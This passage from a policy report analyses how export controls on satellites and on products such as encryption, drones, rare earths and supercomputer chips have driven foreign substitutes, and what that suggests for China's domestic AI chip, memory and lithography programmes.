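The most dramatic figure, a fall from about 70 to under 30 per cent, is also the least clear. Blakey, whose association lobbies for the aerospace industry, described it as a fall in the share of "space commerce" by 2008 and cited CSIS as the source. Dwyer and colleagues describe a similar fall in the ten years after 1995. In their text it is a share of geostationary communications satellites, but in the chart beside it, it is a share of satellite exports. The chart's label is more plausible, since American companies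 built 62 per cent of the commercial geostationary satellites launched from 2002 to 2006. If the label is right, the figure excludes American companies' domestic sales.

Flight International reports that European makers won 16 orders in 2000 and American makers won 13, figures that also come from the Satellite Industry Association. Orders are the best early sign of how customers reacted, but with only 29 in total, a few contracts could change the shares sharply. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports that the association's director told members of Congress it was "impossible to attribute all" of the loss to export controls.

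The government bodies behind these studies had interests too. The Air Force wanted healthy suppliers, and the Commerce Department stood to regain authority over satellites if Congress changed the law. Their surveys relied heavily on companies' own accounts of their losses. The Space Foundation, which also favoured reform, admitted that much of the earlier evidence was anecdotal, but some results from its own survey rest on only 16 or 24 replies.

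### How much of the decline the rule explains

Hoffner argues that reformers greatly overstated the effect of ITAR-free satellites, and gives five reasons.

- Most studies stop by 2008. The American revenue share was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while ITAR still applied.
- The years 1996 to 1998 are a poor baseline. Companies record a satellite's revenue when it is launched, often three years or more after the order, so much of the revenue in those years came from satellites ordered under the earlier ITAR regime.
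- The sharpest fall coincided with the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession. The satellite telephone companies Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled a large constellation.
- Almost nobody was selling ITAR-free satellites by the time the reform took effect in 2014.
- Europe and China had military and economic reasons to build up their space industries whatever Washington did.

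The strongest argument against the reformers' case is timing. The Space Review puts the delay between contract and revenue at 20 to 30 months, so orders placed after the rule changed in early 1999 would hardly have affected revenue before 2001. Yet the American share, previously 63 per cent, averaged only 52 per cent from 1999 to 2001. About half of the total decline therefore came too early for lost orders to explain much of it, although licensing delays could have held up some launches.

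The Iridium and Globalstar constellations also distort the comparison. American companies built most of their satellites, which raised the American share in the late 1990s. If satellites below geostationary orbit are left out, the launch share fell by 10 percentage points rather than 19.

CSIS had already listed exchange rates, new suppliers and European industrial policy as other causes in 2002. American companies told the Commerce Department that export controls were their main barrier abroad, but they also complained of "buy European" policies. CSIS reports that imports made up 19 per cent of the spacecraft, satellites and parts used in the United States in 1998, and more than 40 per cent in each of the next three years. An export rule does not easily explain why American customers bought more from abroad.

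The industry revenue data behind Hoffner's recovery figure include government satellites, so the American share could have reached 69 per cent because the US government bought more, even if foreign customers stayed away. The figure shows that American manufacturing recovered, but not that every lost customer came back.

Some customers did leave because of the rule. Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to American export controls between 1999 and early 2006, and placed more than six orders with European and Israeli makers. The Space Review also reports that Arabsat, the Arab states' operator, chose Astrium over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, in 2003, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Canada's Telesat made a similar choice. But Astrium did not sell ITAR-free satellites, so these customers were probably avoiding American contractors more than American parts.

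The companies' own estimates of lost sales allow a rough check on the size of the effect. They told the Commerce Department that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $590 million a year. American satellite makers averaged $4.2 billion in revenue from 2002 to 2006, which was 42 per cent of the world total, so that total was about $10 billion a year. The reported losses therefore equal

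0.59 ÷ 10 ≈ 6 percentage points of market share,

compared with a total decline of 21 points. The Space Review's estimate of $2.5 billion to $6 billion lost since 1999 works out at roughly 4 to 9 points over seven years. On these figures the rule explains between a fifth and two-fifths of the decline.

The true figure could be lower, because the companies had a reason to exaggerate and some of the sales were not of satellites. It could be higher if the survey left out sales that companies never bid for, or if each lost order also helped a European competitor improve. Even so, the Aerospace Industries Association's estimate of $21 billion lost from 1999 to 2009 looks much too high, because it is more than three times as much per year as the companies reported for 2003 to 2006.

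### The 2013 reform and the customers who had left

In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments recommended moving many commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list. Congress allowed this in a defence act that President Obama signed on 2 January 2013, and the main changes took effect on 10 November 2014, according to the Office of Space Commerce. From then on, export law no longer treated most American communications satellites as munitions.

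But Congress kept the ban on exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, according to the FAA's *Space Export Controls Update* (2014). Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of the reform, said in 2016 that no American content, however insignificant, could go to China, even inside a foreign product. One American part could therefore still keep a French satellite off a Chinese rocket. The reform did almost nothing for buyers who had wanted ITAR-free satellites so they could launch them on Chinese rockets.

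The ban did limit China's launch business. Long March rockets carried two or three geostationary satellites a year for makers outside China before the rules changed, and none in the first few years afterwards. De Selding concludes in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant* that ITAR held back China's launch exports but did not slow its rocket development at all, because China's domestic demand for launches was strong.

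William Reinsch, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, predicted before the reform that American companies would not get their customers back. "This is market share that is permanently lost," he said in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *U.S. Export Control Reform* also casts doubt on a recovery, because foreign makers had built up orders and business relationships over more than a decade.

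Reinsch's forecast was too gloomy for the industry as a whole, since the American revenue share passed its late-1990s level before the reform took effect. Chinese operators could not return while the ban remained. It is harder to tell how many other foreign customers came back because of the reform, since the recovery had begun years earlier. Thales kept buying American parts. In April 2026 it told Space Intel Report that it still spent more than $100 million a year in the United States, and called American technology restrictions a risk but "not a showstopper".

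## When export controls produce substitutes and when they do not

After 1999, European satellite makers replaced the American parts that were easiest to replace and kept buying the rest. Some other buyers facing export controls have built full substitutes within a few years, while others have failed to do so after decades of trying. The sixth premise of the argument for oversight depends on how hard AI hardware is to replace, because supplier states can set conditions only while buyers have no alternative.

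### When building a substitute pays

Suppose a buyer depends on an imported product and could pay to develop its own version. Let p be the chance in any year that the supplier cuts the buyer off, and L the loss from a year without the product. The buyer plans T years ahead. The substitute takes d years to build, so it gives protection for T − d years. It costs F to develop, and c more per year to use than the import. Building pays when the losses it can be expected to prevent exceed its cost:

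p × L × (T − d) > F + c × (T − d)

If L = 40, F = 100 and c = 5, in billions of dollars, and T = 10 years, building a substitute that is ready at once pays when p exceeds 37.5 per cent. If the substitute takes four years, the buyer has only six years to recover the fixed cost, and the threshold rises to about 54 per cent. Other changes move the threshold much further.

| Building time | Other change | Building pays if p is above |
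|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37.5% |
| 4 years | None | 54% |
| 4 years | Market half as big (L = 20, c = 2.5) | 96% |
| 4 years | Substitute prevents only half the loss | Never pays |
| 8 years | None | Never pays |
| 8 years | Buyer plans 20 years ahead | 33% |
| Any | Someone else has already paid F | 12.5% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the decision depends heavily on how far ahead the buyer plans. A company that plans ten years ahead would not start an eight-year project even if it were certain to be cut off, while a government that plans twenty years ahead would start once the risk reached one in three.

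The last row also applies to a buyer that has already built its substitute, since it can't get F back. It will keep using the substitute as long as p stays above c ÷ L, or 12.5 per cent. So if a supplier's actions push a buyer's estimate of p above 54 per cent and the buyer builds a substitute, the supplier has to bring that estimate down to 12.5 per cent to win it back.

Governments also build substitutes for prestige, for their armed forces or to earn money from exports. The model leaves out these motives, any of which can justify a project that fails the test. It treats each year's cut-off as a separate event, although a real one may last longer than a year. It also treats p as fixed, although each new control on one country can raise other countries' estimates of p. Finally, it counts a substitute only as insurance against a cut-off, although a buyer with an alternative can also turn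 down demands that it would otherwise have to accept.

### Why buyers prepare, and why a dominant state may bind itself

That last point is central to *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), which models a dominant state, or hegemon, that controls an input other countries need. First, every government sets policies for its own industries, such as subsidies for a domestic alternative. Then, before production begins, the hegemon threatens to cut off the input to any foreign firm that refuses its demands, which may be payments, trade restrictions or political concessions.

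A firm will accept any demand that costs less than losing the input. The hegemon's power is therefore the gap between what the firm earns with the input and what it could earn without it. If those figures are 100 and 60, the hegemon can demand up to 40, and a demand for the full 40 leaves the firm with 60 whether it complies or refuses. The firm's government can improve this outcome only by building up an alternative beforehand, which raises the 60. Making the firm better at using the hegemon's input doesn't help, because the hegemon would take the gain.

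In the simplest version of the model, every country bars the hegemon's product completely. The hegemon then has no power, and everyone is worse off than if nobody had made threats. One country's exit can also prompt others to leave. The main example is a payment system, which is more useful the more people use it, so each departure makes staying less attractive. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". They treat the complete break as an extreme result, and their general model predicts only a tendency in that direction.

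The hegemon can do better by limiting in advance how much it takes. If it could credibly promise to take only 10 of the 100, the firm would keep 90, the firm's government would have much less reason to pay for an alternative, and the hegemon would collect 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this is one reason powerful states support international organisations whose rules constrain them. For chips, the equivalent would be a promise that buyers who pass inspection keep their supply. Washington has made such a promise harder to believe by replacing its rules on AI chips several times in two years.

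In a sequel, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare putting pressure on firms with putting pressure on governments. A hegemon gains from targeting firms when a demand harms the firm little but benefits the hegemon a lot. Nvidia's demand for customer lists is a good example, because a cloud company gives up some privacy and Washington could learn who is renting the chips. But governments decide whether to subsidise a substitute, and they may object to the demand more than their companies do.

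The theory also explains why a small rival can matter so much. When a hegemon withdraws its share of an imported input, the effective price of what remains rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − ω))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

where ω is the share the hegemon controls and σ measures how easily buyers can replace one country's version with another's. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace. At that value, a hegemon with 95 per cent of supply can raise the price about 47-fold, and one with 85 per cent about 11-fold. For ordinary goods they set σ at 6, and the same two shares give increases of only 82 and 46 per cent. They did not estimate σ for chips. If leading chips are as hard to replace as financial services, a rival that took a tenth of the market would remove most of the supplier states' power to hurt buyers.

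### Products that others could already make

Through most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only with weakened encryption. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, so programmers abroad could use it. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong methods, and 54 of those used IDEA, a cipher developed in Switzerland. On average, the foreign products were comparable in quality to American ones.

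The German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than US export controls let German banks get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, according to a US government advisory group that Hoffman and colleagues quote. The controls had given Brokat an opening in a business much larger than encryption. European governments and companies were also telling customers that all American encryption had a back door, and Chinese officials later made a similar claim about the H20.

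Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied for looser rules, helped pay for the survey. The survey counted products, not sales, and did not update its figures for American products, so it cannot show that foreign makers were gaining ground. A 1996 government study had found that American software still dominated world markets. As late as 2001, the US Department of Commerce argued that encryption controls could be "very effective" because a core group of companies supplied much of the market. But it kept relaxing the controls, and by 2007 companies could export most commercial encryption products to nearly every country after a one-time technical review. Foreign substitutes were good enough to make the controls hard to defend, even though they had not displaced American software.

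Substitutes for American armed drones took longer to appear. The United States sold its drones to very few allies, partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states that discourages exports of large unmanned aircraft. China, which is not a member, sold its own models to countries in the Middle East and Africa. Turkey, which had wanted American drones, developed the Bayraktar TB2 instead and later sold it to Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Poland, among others. The TB2 was smaller and simpler than the American Reaper, and its makers could buy a camera from Canada and an engine from Austria. When Canada stopped supplying the camera in 2020, a Turkish company provided a replacement. The United States loosened its own export policy that year.

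In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan announced that its exporters would need a separate licence for each sale to that country of three chemicals used in chipmaking: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Japan supplied more than 90 per cent of South Korea's imports of two of the three. The economists Makioka and Zhang estimate that the measure cut Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 87.9 per cent. They found no such fall for the other two, perhaps partly because Japan allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist that December.

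South Korean buyers turned to the United States and Taiwan for hydrogen fluoride and to Belgium for photoresist. Their government announced a seven-year programme of 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) to make strategic products at home. Production of all three chemicals in South Korea rose, some of it in factories owned by Japanese companies. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States also rose, so some of what South Korea bought from the United States may have been made in Japan.

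Kim (2024) maintains that Japan applied no restrictions in practice and that the announcement alone made Korean companies change suppliers. If so, a rise in p was enough to make them switch, without any refusal. ETNews reports that South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from 19,835 tons in 2019 to 4,942 in 2020, when China supplied about three-quarters of its total imports. But by mid-2022, imports from Japan were rising again and the Japanese newspaper Nikkei was describing South Korea's efforts to produce its own materials as stagnant, according to The Asia Business Daily's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*.

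### China's supercomputers after 2015

In 2013 China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer, using American processors. Its designers at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) planned to replace its Intel Xeon Phi chips with a newer version and pass 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations a second) in 2016. But the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to supply chips to certain Chinese supercomputer projects, and then refused one, as Intel confirmed to The Register (2015). American officials were worried about nuclear research. The refusal covered NUDT and three national supercomputing centres.

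In June 2016 China announced a different machine, Sunway TaihuLight, which was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test and used only Chinese processors. The timing all but rules out the common explanation that the machine resulted from the American refusal. Feldman (2016) notes in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* that the designers had already planned to use the new Chinese processor, and that the embargo "probably didn't impact" their schedule. An earlier chip in the same line had been running in another Chinese supercomputer since 2011.

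NUDT designed its own substitute for the refused chips, the Matrix-2000. *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017) gives its peak speed as about 2.5 trillion operations a second, more than twice that of the Intel chip it replaced. The newer Intel chip that Washington had refused could do about 3.5 trillion. The upgraded machine was more than a year late, according to TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year*, and still used Intel's ordinary Xeon processors beside the Chinese ones. NUDT had taken roughly two and a half years to replace one component, with a chip about 70 per cent as fast as the one it was refused.

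The refusal had a larger effect on later plans. In a September 2016 talk, the American computer scientist Jack Dongarra summed up the Chinese response as "Anything but from the US". His *International HPC Activities* describes three separate Chinese programmes for supercomputer processors and a plan to use no American chips in the next generation of machines. American officials took this seriously, and a meeting report from the US National Security Agency and Department of Energy concluded that China had reached "near-peer status" in supercomputing.

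TaihuLight was harder to use than its ranking suggests. Its processor could do about 22 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, compared with 7 for Intel's newest chip at the time, so it often had to wait for data. On a test that depends heavily on memory, it reached 0.3 per cent of its top speed. Programs also had to be rewritten, and ten people worked on adapting one climate model, which grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000.

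A decade later China leads the ranking again, but its top machine still places lower in AI computing than in scientific computing. LineShine, in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 and kept it in November. It came fourth on a test using the less precise arithmetic common in AI, at 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is about the top speed of 8,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes the lower placing to the machine's lack of specialised accelerators. The ranking also includes only machines whose owners enter them. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the big cloud companies took part.

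### Rare earths and the option of using less

A buyer who can't make a product may be able to use less of it. China mined 98 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent. Shipments to Japan reportedly stopped that September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats. Prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold, depending on the metal. China ended the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

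New mines did little to help, and China still does about 90 per cent of rare-earth processing. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a processing plant in Malaysia began production in 2013. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened in 2015, but its owner soon went bankrupt and the mine stayed shut until 2018. Sixteen years after the price shock, *Artificial Intelligence* gives rare-earth processing a concentration index of 8,100, the same as advanced chip packaging.

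Manufacturers found it easier to redesign their products. Alfaro and colleagues collected about 30,000 patents related to rare earths and used a language model to identify those that reduced or replaced the use of the metals and to assign each to an industry. They compared industries that depended heavily on rare earths with others, before and after 2010. For each standard deviation of extra dependence, an industry outside China produced 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. The researchers found no similar effect inside China, where rare earths stayed plentiful. A South Korean company, for example, designed a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet and cited the price rise as a reason in its patent.

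The comparison is between industries, so it does not show that the restrictions left other countries better off overall. Alfaro and colleagues estimate the overall effect separately, with a trade model. In the model, if technology stays fixed, China gains a lot from restricting exports and other countries lose. If companies can redirect their research towards saving rare earths, almost all of that loss disappears. This happens when an input is hard to replace with labour or other inputs, because a shortage then makes any way of saving it very valuable.

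The surge in patents faded after 2015, once the metals were cheap again. The designs remained, but China kept its control of processing and used it again in 2025.

### Jet engines and Soviet computers

Jet engines suggest that export controls don't always defeat themselves, as they did with encryption and drones. China began developing the WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s, and for most of the time since then its air force has relied on engines from Russia. The WS-10 entered service only around 2010, after long trouble with reliability. China's C919 airliner, which began commercial flights in 2023, uses engines from a joint venture between the American company GE and the French company Safran. Turbine blades have to survive gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and engineers learn to make them mainly through years of testing and failure. Engineers can't fully write down this tacit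 knowledge, and it is hard to copy from a finished engine.

The Soviet Union had capable computer designers, but in the late 1960s its leaders decided to build machines compatible with IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. The Soviet versions arrived in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet engineers could study the design and run IBM's software, but their factories struggled to make reliable circuits and disk drives in large numbers, and Western controls kept much of the best production equipment out of reach. The Soviet bloc remained behind in computing until it collapsed.

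### What separates the cases

| Case | Other makers | Know-how | Who faced the restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Many | Mostly published | Most foreign buyers | Comparable products within years |
| Armed drones | Several | Moderate, with parts on sale | Most countries | Simpler substitutes, widely exported |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Several | Moderate | South Korea | New suppliers within a year, some return to Japan |
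| Supercomputer chips | Few | Hard, but China had begun | Four Chinese institutions | Slower chip, over a year late |
| Rare earths | Almost none | Hard to process | All foreign buyers | Lower use, little new processing |
| Jet engines | Few | Very hard | China | Decades late |
| Soviet computers | Few | Hard to manufacture | Soviet bloc | Copies a generation behind |

Countries can replace a restricted good fastest when rival suppliers already exist. South Korea found new sources of hydrogen fluoride within a year because companies elsewhere already made it. But rival suppliers can also reduce the incentive to develop a substitute at home. China could use Russian engines in its fighters, which reduced the harm from the Western refusal to sell it engines and probably made developing its own less urgent.

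Extra money speeds up the development of substitutes less when the knowledge required is tacit. A tenfold rise in rare-earth prices that lasted several years barely moved processing out of China, and few governments could create a stronger incentive. However, tacit knowledge is the easiest factor to misjudge in hindsight, because any project that took thirty years looks difficult afterwards.

Broadening a ban can encourage substitutes or hinder them. A ban on nearly every foreign buyer, like the one on encryption, creates a large market for alternatives, but extending a ban to parts and tools makes alternatives harder to build. Turkey could buy cameras and engines for its drone, and NUDT could keep using Intel's ordinary processors, while Soviet factories lacked production equipment. A ban on only the finished product therefore gives the supplier little lasting protection when the customer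 can still buy all the parts.

A large home market spreads the fixed cost of developing a substitute over more sales. That was not enough for the Soviet Union, whose computer factories had a guaranteed market but little competition. China's supercomputers show that a government can also develop substitutes without many customers if it cares enough about weapons research or prestige.

Seven cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially since products that are hard to make also tend to have few makers. The list is also biased, because people remember attempts to build a substitute, such as the drone that got built and the engine that kept failing. A buyer that compared the costs and decided to keep importing leaves no attempt to study.

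### EUV machines, memory and AI chips

EUV lithography looks most like jet engines, and in some ways harder to copy, because China can't buy even a second-best EUV machine from anyone. A follower knows that the technology works, but still has to learn how to make thousands of very precise parts work together.

The Dutch already withhold every EUV machine from China, so p, the probability of a cut-off, is effectively 100 per cent, and further refusals cannot add to China's incentive to build a substitute. In the example above, when a cut-off is certain, building a substitute is worthwhile if it takes less than about 7 years on a ten-year horizon, or 17 years on a twenty-year one. A patient government will therefore try, and further threats cannot discourage it. The supplier states can only make building one take longer, by withholding parts, materials and expertise.

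High-bandwidth memory is probably easier to replace. Three companies already make it, so more than one firm can learn how, and China's CXMT already makes ordinary DRAM. CXMT would still have to learn to join the stacked chips and produce them reliably, which looks more like the problem NUDT faced in 2015 than like the problem of making turbine blades. The present shortage also gives buyers everywhere a reason to welcome a fourth maker.

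The design of AI chips is easier still to replace, since several companies besides Nvidia have their own. As with TaihuLight, users of a new design have to adapt their software, which takes time and reduces performance. But a designer in China still needs a factory and memory, so a Chinese AI chip can be available early and remain scarce. Chinese developers can also look for ways to use less compute, as manufacturers looked for ways to use less of the rare earths.

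Malaysia and Brazil, by contrast, have markets too small to justify developing an AI chip industry, whatever they think of American reliability. They wouldn't need one if a Chinese company offered them good enough chips, because China would already have paid the fixed cost. In the example, the risk of a cut-off needed to justify switching then falls from 54 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Controls aimed at China may therefore help create the alternative that later frees other countries from American conditions. But while China is short of chips itself, it will have few to sell to other countries.

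## Domestic chip programmes since the 2022 controls

By the end of 2026, Chinese companies were making AI chips in large numbers and looking for customers abroad. Their output was still a small fraction of what American designers sold, and it depended on foreign machines and partly on foreign memory.

### SMIC's most advanced process

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes chips for Huawei, as TSMC does for Nvidia. SMIC has no EUV machines, so its best process in mass production, N+3, uses older DUV machines to print the finest patterns in several passes. This slows production and makes defects in each layer more likely. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead in density until 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and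 ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3. The processor's circuits were denser than before, but it was still much less energy-efficient than foreign rivals.

The American controls of October 2022 were partly meant to keep Chinese firms from making transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel, according to American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (2024). SMIC now makes them in volume. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives SMIC's total capacity as 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month. That is equal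 in area to about 500,000 of the twelve-inch wafers used for advanced chips, so the capacity forecast for 2026 would be roughly 12 per cent of the total.

SMIC does not publish its yields, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Tom's Hardware reports that they are substantially lower than TSMC's, and cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's production cycle for Huawei's Ascend chips takes about eight months, against three at TSMC for similar processes. Low yields hurt AI chips most because those chips are large. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, and a chip of area A₀ has yield Y₀, then a chip of area A has yield

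Y = Y₀^(A ÷ A₀)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² chip would have a yield of only 12 per cent. This probably explains why Huawei's newest AI chip uses two pieces of silicon of about 400 mm² each, while the previous model used two of about 665 mm². By the same formula, the change would raise the yield of each piece from 18 to 35 per cent. The 70 per cent is an assumption, so these figures illustrate the problem but do not measure SMIC's actual yields.

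### Huawei's chips and yearly output

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions. The 950DT has HBM, while the 950PR uses slower memory that is easier to get. This makes the 950PR suited to processing a user's prompt, the stage of inference that depends least on memory speed. Both versions do 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei compensates by linking more chips. It plans a system of 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, although distant chips may have to wait for one another's data.

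Software is another weakness. Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese developer DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Even with their help, DeepSeek could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported by The Decoder. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. For 2026, Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column converts them into H100-equivalents, which compare chips by peak arithmetic speed.

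| Chip | Source of memory | Chips made in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

About 43 per cent of this computing power therefore depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans.

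Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is

0.88 ÷ 23 ≈ 3.8 per cent,

and the uncertainty in both estimates allows at most 6 per cent. Google and Amazon design AI chips too, so Huawei's share of all American-designed supply is lower. If Nvidia provides between 60 and 86 per cent of the world's new AI compute, the range that the two earlier estimates of its share suggest, the total is between 27 million and 38 million H100-equivalents. Nearly all of that is American-designed, and Huawei's output equals 2.3 to 3.3 per cent of it. Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80 per cent of the compute from Chinese designers, which would bring China's total to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 4 per cent. That may be slightly low, since another Chinese designer, Cambricon, was aiming to make 500,000 AI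 chips in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports.

These shares matter most for a race between the two countries, but the absolute amount also matters for oversight. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, running at 40 per cent of its top speed, could in principle repeat the training of Grok 4 in about five and a half months. DeepSeek's experience suggests that Chinese developers could not yet do this easily, but the obstacle would be software rather than a lack of chips.

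Huawei could match the abandoned Diffusion Framework's three-year cap for a country, about 50,000 H100s, by exporting 6 per cent of one year's production. It is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). For now it has few chips to spare. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

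### Memory

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to have used up its share by the end of 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on smugglers and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

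Epoch AI uses those figures to forecast what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It multiplies Nvidia's advantage in usable memory by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei's output of chips made with Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold in two years, to around 1 million H100-equivalents, but would only double as a share of Nvidia's output, to 1 per cent. By then Huawei's main problem would be the speed of its processors, which a better memory supply cannot fix. Huawei's output would rise from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running trained models.

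Estimates for later years span a wider range. If China's HBM production grew 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, which Epoch AI considers optimistic, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei now expects its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, and that CXMT has begun mass production of a new generation of ordinary DRAM. These developments do not change Huawei's position much, because a faster processor still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which remains Huawei's scarcest part.

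### Chipmaking machines

China has started to make its own immersion DUV machines, which project light through a layer of water to print finer patterns. Potkin, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identifies the maker as Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai that has absorbed teams from other Chinese lithography firms. It reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that a factory needs machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, which a handful of early models cannot demonstrate. For now, the Chinese machines are mainly useful as insurance in case the Netherlands and Japan stop servicing the machines Chinese factories already have.

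The EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers working under false names, finished a prototype machine in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces extreme ultraviolet light, but it had made no working chips by December. The team had salvaged parts from old ASML machines and was struggling most with the mirrors, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss.

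The Chinese government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. China should be faster because it has hired people who have done this before. But mass production comes later than a first working chip from a prototype, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese advanced lithography machines will be ready before 2030.

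### What happened to companies under American restrictions

The most direct evidence on how controls affect Chinese companies comes from comparing firms that BIS put on the Entity List with similar firms that it did not. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) does this for 149 listed companies, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. The effect on revenue grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth. Profits and solvency did not change significantly, so the companies shrank but mostly survived. This last finding is weaker because the sample includes only companies that reported results for at least three years after listing. That requirement also excludes companies that BIS listed after 2022.

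*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), also found a decline in patenting. Companies listed between 2013 and 2019 filed 9.9 per cent fewer patent applications, or 14.0 per cent fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, and it was smaller at companies that already had many patents.

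Studies disagree on whether Chinese companies spend more on research after being placed on the US Entity List. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that placement on the list raised the research intensity of manufacturers on China's stock exchanges by 16.58 per cent in the following year, partly through government subsidies. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also finds more research spending, and more patents, among companies on the Chinese stock market from 2017 to 2022. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched companies on the Entity List with similar companies that were not on it over 2015 to 2022 and found no increase.

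Falling sales might explain part of the disagreement. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue. If a company kept its research budget unchanged while its revenue fell by 14 per cent, its research intensity would rise by about 16 per cent, and Albertson and colleagues found that revenue fell by much more than 14 per cent. Listed companies are also larger than most others and better placed to get state help.

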